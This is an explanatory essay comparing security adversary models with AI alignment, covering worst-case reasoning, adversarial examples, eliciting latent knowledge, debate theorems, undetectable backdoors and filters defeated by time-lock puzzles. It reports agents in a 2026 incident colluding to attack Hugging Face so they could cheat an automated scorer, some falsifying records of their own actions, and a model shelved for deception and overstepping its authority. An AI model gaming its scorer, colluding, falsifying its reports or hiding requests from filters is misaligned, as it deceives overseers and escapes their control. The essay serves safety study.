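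Jackson and colleagues say that the classical method works in fields such as nuclear power because engineers there can specify the possible failures in advance. This overstates how well reactor engineers could do so. General Electric gave up in the 1950s partly because its staff could not list the failures, and the studies that followed left out mistakes that proved decisive. An AI system with bad goals poses a harder problem because, unlike a reactor, it might search for a failure its analysts missed, and that failure would then be the most likely one. The workshop leaves most of this problem open because it concentrated on people misusing AI and covered only part of the risk that a system escapes human control.

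Russell doubts that developers can make such estimates yet. In a January 2026 webinar summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he suggested that the acceptable chance of human extinction from AI might be one in 100 million per year, which is 10,000 times stricter than the NRC's core damage guideline of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Companies object that they do not know how to comply with any limit on risk. Russell compares them to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers and tells regulators it can promise nothing because nobody knows how the birds work. According to the summary, quantitative risk assessment remains impossible because nobody understands how large language models work, and malicious users looking for weaknesses make the problem harder.

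Russell again concludes that developers may need to build AI in some other way. The history of reactors partly supports him. Rasmussen's team also began assessing risk before they knew how, and their probability estimates were poor, but their work revealed the importance of small leaks. They could do this because they had drawings of every pipe and valve. An AI risk assessment might likewise reveal a neglected danger long before anyone should trust its probabilities, but its analysts would have no comparable description of the system.

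Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, use reactors as a warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a problem is especially dangerous if it involves fast processes, narrow margins, feedback that amplifies itself, and complications that make the system hard to predict. Reactors have all four. Less than 1 percent of the neutrons from splitting uranium emerge after a delay, and a reactor is controllable only because its chain reaction depends on them. If the reaction can grow without these delayed neutrons, power can multiply many times in a second, too fast for a person to react. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligent AI would have the same features, but that its builders would understand it far less than engineers understand reactors and would get no second attempt after a failure.

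Transformer's *Book Review* considers the five pages on reactors and Chernobyl misplaced in a book that explains too little about AI. But the comparison does counter the optimistic argument that people who understand a dangerous technology will handle it safely. Reactor physicists had equations for the chain reaction and could measure it, yet they still lost control of it. Chernobyl is weaker evidence that experts cannot foresee such failures, because some Soviet engineers knew about the defects beforehand.

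In a passage of the book quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a second lesson from Chernobyl, that people struggle to believe in an "unthinkable" disaster even after it has begun. Hours after the explosion, plant managers were still reporting that the reactor was intact and ordering workers to pump water into it. Soviet engineers later changed the control rods and fuel in the remaining reactors of the same type, some of which ran for decades afterwards.

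## What an adversary model specifies, and what alignment has in its place

An adversary model lets a designer decide which attacks a system has to survive. It usually has four parts:

- the attacker's goal, meaning the result that counts as success, such as reading a message or melting a reactor core
- its access, meaning what it can observe and what it can do
- its knowledge of the system before it starts (cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key)
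- its resources, such as time, computing power, equipment and accomplices

These four parts settle arguments about particular attacks. The designer has to stop any attack that stays within the model's limits, however strange it looks, and may ignore any that needs more than the model allows.

| Field | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Work out which of two messages the sender encrypted | Chooses messages and sees the encrypted results | Everything except the key | A stated amount of computing time and data |
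| Byzantine fault tolerance | Not specified | Faulty units may send anything to anyone | No limit | At most f faulty units out of 3f + 1 |
| Reactor accidents | None, because failures happen by chance | Accidents on an official list | None | One listed accident plus one further failure |
| Reactor sabotage | Damage the plant enough to release radiation | Comes by land, water or computer network, perhaps with an employee's help | Which equipment to destroy | A fixed but secret number of people and weapons |
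| Alignment | Unknown, and possibly harmless | Whatever the developer connects, plus anything the system can reach from there | Much of what people have published, including work on AI safety | Uncertain, and growing with each new model |

A blank entry is acceptable if another entry sets a limit. Lamport and his colleagues did not need to know what a traitorous general wanted, because they capped the number of traitors. NIST could fill in its row even though nobody has encountered an attacker with a large quantum computer. The alignment row has no firm limit in any column. Developers can decide part of the access column, for example by not connecting a model to the internet, but they can only estimate the rest.

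### Users, models and training

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "adversary", which alignment researchers may use to mean a person who misuses an AI system, the trained model itself, or the process that trains it.

A hostile user is easy to describe. He might want an AI model to write malicious software. He can send it text and read its answers, usually cannot see its weights, and can keep trying until his money runs out or the company closes his account. If the company publishes the weights, he gains far more access and the designer has to revise the adversary model, but can still write one. The complaint that worst-case alignment prepares for unseen failures does not apply here, because companies can observe such users.

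Worst-case alignment mainly concerns the trained model. Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that if a model has bad goals, blocking most of its options would achieve little, because it would search for gaps. Yudkowsky agrees, but they differ about the model's likely resources. Yudkowsky gives more weight to the possibility that a model becomes so capable during training that it escapes from a computer with no network connection, perhaps by exploiting unknown physics, which would make the training run itself dangerous. Shlegeris thinks such a model would probably just wait for its developers to connect it to the internet, because they will want to earn money from it. The laboratory's most important decision would then be whether to release the model.

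Developers train models with gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a model's weights, each of which improves its score on the training tasks. Unlike an adversary, gradient descent does not search for models that will hurt people, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it might produce. Shlegeris points out that if half of those models were safe, humanity would have a 50 percent chance of surviving. Blocking half of a hostile model's options would give far less protection.

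The value of a safety test also depends on what proportion of trained models are dangerous. Suppose a test passes every safe model and catches nine in ten dangerous ones, and a developer discards any model that fails and trains another. If 1 percent of trained models are dangerous, then out of 1,000 models, 990 safe ones and one dangerous one will pass, so about 0.1 percent of the models that pass are dangerous. If 99 percent are dangerous, ten safe models and 99 dangerous ones will pass, so about 91 percent of the models that pass are dangerous.

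The developer could tell these situations apart by counting how many models failed, but only if the test catches nine in ten. That is hard to check when the models may be hiding their goals.

Shlegeris mentions an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that training has more paths to a deceptive model than to a reliably aligned one. This claim about proportions could be true even though nothing in the training process is trying to deceive anyone. Shlegeris thinks researchers often confuse it with the claim that something is working against them, and he wrote his post after catching himself making that mistake.

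### Replies to the charge that a scenario is far-fetched

Shlegeris lists six reasons for planning around bad outcomes and, for five of them, gives a reply to a critic who finds the scenario far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to the critic |
|---|---|
| Something is searching for harmful actions | The action would be strange if chosen at random, but it is not chosen at random. Show that there is no search, or that harmful actions are absent or too hard to find. |
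| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | The scenario is not far-fetched. We should argue about the proportions. |
| A solution to the worst case also covers milder ones | The scenario may be unlikely, but a solution to it would work in any case, and nobody has shown that the problem is impossible. |
| Work makes the most difference in fairly bad cases | Things will probably go better than this, but this is where my work could change the result. |
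| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | This one probably won't happen, but it is still worth ruling out. |

The remaining reason, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that people's plans are usually too optimistic. A natural reply is to point to similar projects that went worse than expected.

The argument about making the most difference depends on a simple formula. Let x be the progress that researchers have made minus the difficulty of the problem, and suppose that the chance of success is

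P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A little more progress raises P, the probability of success, at a rate of P(1 − P). This rate is 0.25 when P is 50 percent and about 0.01 when P is 1 percent or 99 percent, so the same work raises P about 25 times as much when success and failure are equally likely. A researcher who expects things to go well should therefore prepare for a world somewhat worse than the likely one, and a researcher who expects disaster should prepare for a better one. This gives little reason to assume the worst possible case, because extra work is nearly useless there.

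To illustrate the fifth reason, Shlegeris imagines a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and corrupts the data. He does not think this is likely, but he guesses that there are about 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 10 percent.

Mary Phuong, another researcher, suggested reducing the list to two questions: when people should believe that things will go badly, and when they should concentrate on the cases where they do. Brooks's complaint about unfalsifiable claims applies to beliefs, not to a choice of which cases to work on. Critics who think that choice wastes effort need a different argument.

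### Pope's objection that training has no adversary

In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that computer security is a poor guide to training AI. A defence that stops 99 percent of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. But a training method that produces a well-behaved model 99 percent of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat the method.

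Pope accepted that hostile users would attack finished models, but pointed out that ChatGPT was not trying to break its own rules. He said the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children. He also denied that a model has to withstand every possible input. Enough pain or exhaustion can make a good person behave badly, yet people do not conclude that nobody has good values. A good person tries to stay out of such situations, and Pope thought developers could train a model to do the same.

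Some of this criticism is based on a misreading of the security mindset. Pope took it to mean that intuitions from computer security predict which alignment research will succeed, but Schneier had described a broader habit that extends beyond computers, and one of his main examples was a toy ant farm.

Yudkowsky's dialogue for MIRI, written six years earlier, contains an answer to Pope's main point. In it, he argues that the danger comes from optimisation, whether or not anyone is hostile. Gradient descent is a powerful optimiser, and it reinforces whatever scores well. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant truth, training will produce confident mistakes, even though nobody intended them.

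This answer works well for flaws in the scoring, but it does not establish that training will produce a model with hidden bad goals. A model that shares its developers' aims and one waiting for an opportunity to act on hidden bad goals can behave identically during training. They then get the same score, so scoring does not lead gradient descent to favour either. How often the dangerous kind appears is again a question of proportions, which neither Pope nor Yudkowsky had measured.

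Pope's 99 percent is also less reassuring when developers train many models. If each model independently had a 1 percent chance of turning out badly, the chance that at least one of 69 did would be just over 50 percent. Pope could reply that one bad model need not cause a catastrophe, but that depends on what the model can do, so the columns for access and resources are relevant again.

Pope and Yudkowsky agree about what kind of system developers should aim to build but disagree about how hard it is to build. Pope wants training methods that never create a hostile intelligence, and he acknowledges that a badly misaligned model would be one. Yudkowsky writes that developers should never run a search that will hurt them if it succeeds. In his view, they should not build a system that is harmless only because its defences stop it from finding a way to do harm.

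### Assuming the worst without any limits

Schneier's essay on the security mindset helped inspire worst-case alignment, but two years later he attacked worst-case thinking in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (Schneier, 2010). He recalls a conference where a moderator asked security experts for their nightmare scenarios. They described attacks on the power grid, communications and the financial system, while Schneier's own nightmare was that "people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios".

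He had four objections to worst-case thinking. It counts the possible harm of a decision but ignores the benefits and the likelihood of that harm. It requires anyone who proposes something to prove that disaster is impossible. It rewards ignorance, because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine. It can also justify opposite decisions. For example, building a nuclear plant could lead to a meltdown, but not building it could lead to a power shortage and then anarchy.

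Cryptographers assume the worst every day without running into this last problem. Their method amounts to choosing the design d that gives the smallest value of

max harm(d, a), taken over all attacks a in the set A

The adversary model defines A, the set of attackers a design is judged against. For a cipher, A is enormous because it includes every program that runs within the limits on time and data, but it excludes an attacker who bribes the sender. Different designs have different worst cases within A, so cryptographers can compare them. If A contains everything anyone can imagine, the worst case for every design is total disaster, and cryptographers can no longer use it to compare designs.

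Arguments about AI can easily set one imagined catastrophe against another. A powerful model might escape human control if a company releases it, but if the company holds it back, a less careful rival might release a worse one. Imagining these outcomes does not help anyone decide, because either choice could end in catastrophe. People have to estimate how likely each outcome is, or ask a narrower question, such as whether a certain safeguard would stop a model with certain abilities.

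Schneier writes that anyone proposing a change should have to justify it over the status quo. He was thinking of security measures adopted out of fear, but building a machine more capable than any person is also a change, so his rule does not clearly favour AI developers.

Designers can sometimes do without an adversary model by removing the assumption that an attacker would exploit. Yudkowsky's dialogue borrows an example from a computer security blog. Companies used to send automated email from an invented "do not reply" address on a domain they did not own. Someone registered the domain and began to receive replies and undelivered messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have prevented this without foreseeing such a person by using an address they controlled.

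That precaution was easy to take and obviously sufficient. Nobody has an equally easy way to make an AI system safe whatever its goals, so developers need some description of the danger to decide which protections to use.

### Adversarial examples

Machine-learning researchers have tried worst-case design on a large scale. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a model to make a mistake. In a well-known early experiment, researchers changed the pixels of a picture too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier gave it a different label.

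Many papers proposed defences, and nearly all of them used the same rules. The attacker receives a random image x with the correct label y and may add a change δ no larger than some limit ε. He looks for the δ that maximises

L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L measures how wrong the classifier is. The attacker's goal and permitted actions are exact enough for a computer to carry out the attack.

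In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with a change people wouldn't notice, and found none. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping. Spammers write their messages from scratch, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The most popular justification for studying unnoticeable changes was that someone might subtly alter a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Knocking the sign over is easier and always works, and the paper includes a photograph of one lying on the ground.

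They then tested a respected defence for a program that reads handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it under the standard rules, but it failed every time when they let an attacker change the background freely, provided that the digit stayed readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled the program after a median of six attempts, and the attacker needed to know nothing about how it worked. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that making a model more robust has no clear connection with making it secure unless designers know an attacker's limits.

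Some defences even helped simple attackers, because they made the program less accurate on ordinary images. An attacker could submit unaltered pictures until the program got one wrong. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, thought this argument gave too much weight to how many errors a program makes. An attacker also cares how easy the errors are to find and whether they can be reused. He wanted designers to weigh accuracy against robustness by estimating how often an attacker would be present. One defence was worth the lost accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. This kind of calculation addresses Schneier's complaint about ignoring costs, and it is possible only because the attacker's options have been written down.

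Gilmer and colleagues added the order of play to the usual four parts. A defender who moves second can study an attack and train the model to resist it, while one who moves first has to withstand anything attackers think of later. AI developers would often be in the weaker position of moving first, because they have to choose safeguards before they know what a capable model will do, and the model's training data may include descriptions of those safeguards.

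Defences also kept failing under the standard rules. By 2018, other researchers had shown that 18 of them were weaker than their designers had reported. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), later researchers broke all 13 of the defences from 2018 to 2020 that they examined. The designers had usually tested their defences against standard attacks, but a real attacker adapts to the defence. Many defences had made the model's mistakes harder for standard attacks to find without removing any of them.

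The pattern continued in 2026. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that give a classifier extra, harmless labels. Standard attacks try to move an image to any wrong label and count a harmless one as a success, so testers who relied on them greatly overestimated the defences. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same problem with defences meant to stop people from reconstructing a model's private training data. Simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more of that data. There is now so much of this work that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether language models can break published defences without human help.

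A few defences have held up, but they have large limitations. Training a model on adversarial examples scales poorly to large models and does not protect against other kinds of attack. Other defences come with mathematical guarantees, but these typically cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

These failures matter for alignment because many proposals use one model to judge another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research group FAR.AI, argues that these proposals face serious problems because every current system is vulnerable. If the judge is a neural network with hidden mistakes, a training process that rewards whatever the judge approves is a search for those mistakes. Yudkowsky's point about optimisation applies fully here, even though, as Pope observes, gradient descent has no hostile intentions.

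Research on images had clear rules, so everyone could agree when a defence had failed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the field has made slow progress even on these toy problems and has moved to language models, where the problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. A computer can check whether a change to an image is smaller than a set limit, ε, but no formula defines a harmful answer. The revised version of the paper is titled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

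This field produced broken defences for a decade despite having an adversary model, but the model made the failures visible, as NIST's contest had done for ciphers. A precise model can also mislead people, as it did here when researchers chose a rule that was easy to measure and then treated success under it as security.

### What the incidents of 2026 fill in

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators, whose findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning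 and collaboration*.

The investigators learned a good deal about the agents' goal. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could get a passing score on impossible exercises. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to get information for the others.

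In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that she had expected to find agents stealing the answers, but they already had a way to produce the answers and were worried about being caught. She had also wrongly imagined a handful of agents acting separately. If an expert can be this mistaken about an attack that has already happened, the goals listed in an adversary model written before an attack deserve little confidence.

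The columns for access and resources would have been wrong too. The agents divided up the work, shared discoveries and kept projects going after individual agents had stopped. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. A cautious designer might have planned only for one very capable agent acting alone, because OpenAI had intended to isolate each agent. A fault model that allowed for only a handful of misbehaving agents would also have failed, because more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it.

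The attack also counts against Pope's description of where the danger comes from. In 2023 he could fairly say that users, not chatbots, were doing the searching. In July 2026 no user was trying to trick these agents into misbehaving, yet they searched for a way around the scorer despite instructions to use only the intended method. Pope's point about training still stands, because nobody has shown that gradient descent was aimed at producing agents like this. But the investigation suggests that training can produce models that search for gaps in their supervision while pursuing an ordinary goal such as a passing grade.

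Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for a fuller inquiry, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. Without such an inquiry, the motive in July explains one incident but is little help in predicting another model's motives.

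The evidence is also open to doubt because the records were so long that the investigators relied on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and copies of that model had made up about 5 percent of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but could not rule it out. Some agents had also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents had reasoned about altering records to fool the scorer, not people.

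Cotra found the incident alarming because such behaviour had grown so quickly. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was one agent cheating on its own test. She feels that the July attack covered more than half of the remaining distance to an AI takeover, which would begin with control of the AI company itself. She also expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside such a company. This personal forecast assumes that ambition and secrecy will keep growing along with ability. Her firmer point is that these agents made little effort to hide from people. Agents that tried to hide might leave much less evidence, and the next adversary model would have to cover them.

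On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). She also said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authority and the other of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

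OpenAI held Astra back because its behaviour fell short of a standard, as an engineer might reject a batch of faulty valves. This is a sensible way to deal with a model that misbehaves during tests, and it requires neither an adversary model nor knowledge of Astra's goals. But a company that keeps training new versions until one passes has the same problem as the developer with the imperfect test. The more dangerous models the test would miss, the weaker a pass is as evidence of safety. The record of Astra's predecessor would also have been a poor guide, since Astra was worse at reporting its own actions.

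## Attempts to state alignment as a problem with a formal adversary

Several research groups have tried to avoid the unknowns in alignment's adversary model by choosing a narrower problem that they can define completely. They pick one property to protect, such as truthful answers to a certain kind of question, and let an opponent do anything within stated limits to violate it. Some of this work has produced theorems with the same four parts as a security proof.

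### A builder and a breaker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and traps. Its predictor forecasts what the cameras will show if the system carries out a given plan, and the system chooses plans whose forecasts look good to people. Most plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the cameras could look perfect.

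The predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast the picture correctly. The property to protect is people's ability to get this information out of the predictor. Developers would train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

The researchers search for a training method by playing a game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker describes a way it could fail. The breaker's scenario has to be plausible but not necessarily likely.

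1. The builder proposes training the reporter on scenes that people fully understand, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will also answer truthfully about harder scenes.
2. The breaker supposes that the predictor reasons with a network of linked variables, some as detailed as the voltage on a wire. People reason with a different network, which has variables such as "the diamond is in the room".
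3. The builder describes the reporter that training should find, the "direct translator". It converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
4. The breaker describes another reporter, the "human simulator". It looks only at the plan and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.
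5. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, because nothing in those scenes fools people. Their scores are equal, so training might produce either one. If people mislabelled even one scene, the simulator would score higher because it would copy the mistake. The breaker wins.

The builder can try again by having a person tamper with the vault and then label the scenes, knowing what was done. The breaker then describes a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts but would still miss an attack based on physics that people don't know. The builder might then use AI assistants to extend human knowledge. But training may discover facts with less computation than any process people can follow, and the builder is allowed only a little more computation than an unsafe system needs.

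The game does limit the breaker. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question and gave a clearly wrong answer while knowing it was wrong, and borderline cases do not count. Within those limits, the breaker chooses how the predictor thinks and what training produces. Pope's objection that gradient descent is not hostile does not apply to this method, because the method assumes only that nobody knows which of two equally good reporters training will produce.

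The word "plausible" has no formal definition in the game. The builder may reply that a scenario is implausible, and nothing settles that dispute as clearly as recovering a key settled whether SIKE was secure. Christiano and colleagues compare their informal steps to those of a mathematician who leaves out details that could be filled in. The game also doesn't end in a proof. If a method survived, it would mean that nobody had thought of a counterexample, and its designers would then start testing it.

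They give two reasons for working this way. First, a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people may fail soon after AI reaches human level, with little warning. Second, they think the worst case may be easier to study, since each round needs only an argument about a simple example. The first round shows this advantage by exposing a flaw that no test on easy scenes could reveal.

### Debate between AI systems

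Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a training method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Researchers have proved theorems about it. The property to protect is that the correct answer wins, and the adversary is a dishonest debater. Suppose one AI writes a large program and the other says that one of its functions gives a wrong result. They trace the disagreement through the function until the only question left is which version of a library is installed. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

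Irving and his co-authors proved that debate could help a judge decide much harder questions than the judge could alone. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with a modest amount of time can decide any question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long the computer would take. But perfect play may require unlimited computing power, which no real debater has.

A dishonest debater can hide a mistake where nobody can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can quickly test that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to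 show which one.

In a 2023 version called doubly efficient debate, the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But a debater has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For a computer program, this means documenting every part of it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) adds that debates with an efficient honest opponent are subject to a limit on privacy that also applies to protocols with a single prover. An AI may therefore be unable to convince the judge without revealing the secret information behind its answer.

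Prover-estimator debate keeps the arguments short by letting Bob be unsure where the mistake is.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes, and Alice earns a first reward that is larger the more closely he agrees with her.
2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier estimate was too high, too low or about right. The judge's software draws true or false for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out the answer they imply. Alice gains if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other.
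4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with larger rewards. At the last level, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

In the example, Bob says the number is almost certainly not prime. If Alice offers ten ranges, one of which contains a factor, Bob gives each a one in ten chance of containing it. Alice cannot find the factor either, so she cannot say which estimate is wrong and gains almost nothing.

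An honest Alice needs an argument that survives small doubts about its subclaims. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug favour it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof of 100 steps that must all be right, a 1 percent chance of error in each step could make failure certain, so ρ is 100.

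The theorem concerns questions x of n bits, drawn from some distribution, with correct answers L(x). Both yes and no answers must have proofs that a computer with access to human judgment can check in polynomial time. Each question breaks down through d levels, with q subclaims at each step. F is any set of functions, representing what Alice can compute, and V is her total reward. η can be any positive number, and γ any number between 0 and 1/2.

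- **Completeness.** Suppose one function in F answers the question and all its subclaims correctly with probability at least 1 − γ over the questions, and its decomposition is ρ-stable with probability at least 1 − γ. Then Alice has a strategy in F that, against every possible Bob, gives E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1) with probability at least 1 − 2γ over the questions. The expectation E is over the protocol's own random choices.
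- **Soundness.** For every strategy A in F, there is a Bob for whom E[V] ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η, where E now also averages over the questions. This Bob is a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), and each of its gates may consult a function in F.

If ρ is 4 and d is 2, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/64, or about 0.0156, on a typical question. An Alice who is wrong one time in ten can expect at most about 0.0141 plus η. Telling them apart requires η to be smaller than the difference, about 0.0016, and halving η makes Bob four times larger. The number of subclaims matters more. With ten at each step, the factor q·2^(3q) is about ten billion, so Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's only if she uses very few subclaims.

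The soundness proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him by a procedure nobody can run, because the procedure requires the correct answers. Training still has to find him. Bellare's proof about HMAC had a similar gap between what exists and what anyone can find. An earlier version of the debate theorem was wrong because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the mistake.

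Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave several problems out of their formal analysis, including systematic errors by human judges and information that debaters might hide in their subclaims. Their guarantee also covers only average performance, which is reasonable for a training signal but offers little protection against a model that is almost always honest and lies once, when it matters most. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think debate would not solve the vault problem even if every other difficulty with it disappeared, because a model may contain information that no debate can feasibly explain to people.

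### Hidden backdoors

A deceptive model would behave well until it detected a sign that it could safely misbehave. A model with a backdoor has the same outward behaviour. Like the program with the stored hash, it misbehaves only when it receives a trigger. Cryptographers can define a backdoored model precisely.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, treats the model's trainer as the adversary. Suppose a bank hires a dishonest firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm makes the model approve any application in which one part is a valid digital signature on the rest, and only the firm has the signing key. The paper proves that someone who can only submit applications and read the decisions cannot feasibly find even one application that the clean and altered models treat differently, unless they can forge a signature.

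Someone inspecting the inside of this model might notice the check, so Goldwasser and colleagues built a second backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. It works for a simple kind of model that compares each input with many randomly chosen waves and learns how much weight to give each one. The firm follows the training procedure but cheats when choosing the waves. Moving an input a certain distance in a secret direction then shifts every wave by half a cycle, which reverses the model's answer. Finding that direction is as hard as solving a problem about lattices.

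The results rule out a general method for certifying that a model has no backdoor. They don't show that ordinary training produces such models, since a person has to plant the secret. An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In 2025 Goldwasser and other colleagues described ways to remove one when the correct answers follow a simple pattern. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function f of the input x, a user can choose a random r, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first. This gives f(x), and neither random input is likely to contain the trigger.

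*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano et al., 2024) studies which backdoors a defender can catch and which no defender can. In its game, an attacker chooses a function, and a referee draws a trigger at random from the usual inputs. The attacker then alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but the same answer on nearly all other inputs. The defender receives the trigger and one of the two functions, and must say whether that function is the altered one.

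One defence is to learn the function again. Suppose 1,000 examples are enough to learn it with 1 percent error, and the attacker has changed the answers to one input in a million. The defender uses the suspect function to label 1,000 random inputs, then trains a new function on those labels. The chance that the 1,000 inputs include a changed one is 0.1 percent. If the two functions give different answers for the trigger, the defender reports a backdoor. The defender is wrong at most about 1.1 percent of the time.

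If computing power is unlimited, defence is exactly as hard as learning. With realistic limits, it is strictly easier than learning, but it becomes impossible if the functions are rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can discover how. Large neural networks are probably rich enough, but the ones that training finds are not necessarily obfuscated.

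The defence depends on the trigger being random, because an attacker who could choose it would pick an input that the new function gets wrong. A deceptive model would respond to something specific, such as evidence that nobody was watching, so the encouraging results may not apply to it. The impossibility result is more relevant, because giving the attacker more freedom cannot make defence easier.

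### Requests that a filter cannot recognise

Companies often put a small filter that needs little computing power in front of a large model to block dangerous requests. Ball and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), treat the user as the adversary and give the filter less computing time than the model. The security goal is that no harmful request gets through.

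The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of work to solve. In the original version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by N, the product of two secret primes. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help, but whoever made the puzzle can use the primes as a shortcut. A user hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Under these assumptions, for some models no efficient filter can tell such prompts from harmless ones. A similar result applies to some harmful outputs.

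The theorem shows that such models can exist, but it does not define harm. The scenario is plausible, since an AI agent that can run programs could solve a puzzle of this kind. A company could give the filter as much computing time as the model, but the filter would then cost as much to run and might need safeguards of its own.

### The assumptions after the discoveries of 2026

| Result | Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
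|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | No hard problem | Unaffected |
| Backdoors hidden from people who can only query the model | Nobody can forge signatures | Holds for signatures that rely only on hash functions |
| Backdoors hidden in the weights | A problem about lattices without a repeating pattern is hard | Holds |
| Functions that nobody can defend | Obfuscation is possible | Less certain |
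| Requests that nobody can filter | Time-lock puzzles exist | Uncertain for puzzles that rely on factoring, holds for those that rely on lattices |

The lattice attack of November 2026 exploits a repeating pattern in ML-KEM that the backdoor construction lacks. The lattice puzzles that Ball and colleagues discuss use learning with errors. ML-KEM uses a patterned version of this problem, and the unpatterned version remains a candidate for resisting quantum computers. SPHINCS+, one of the new signature standards, needs only a good hash function, so the first kind of backdoor is safe from both the lattice attack and the undisclosed weaknesses.

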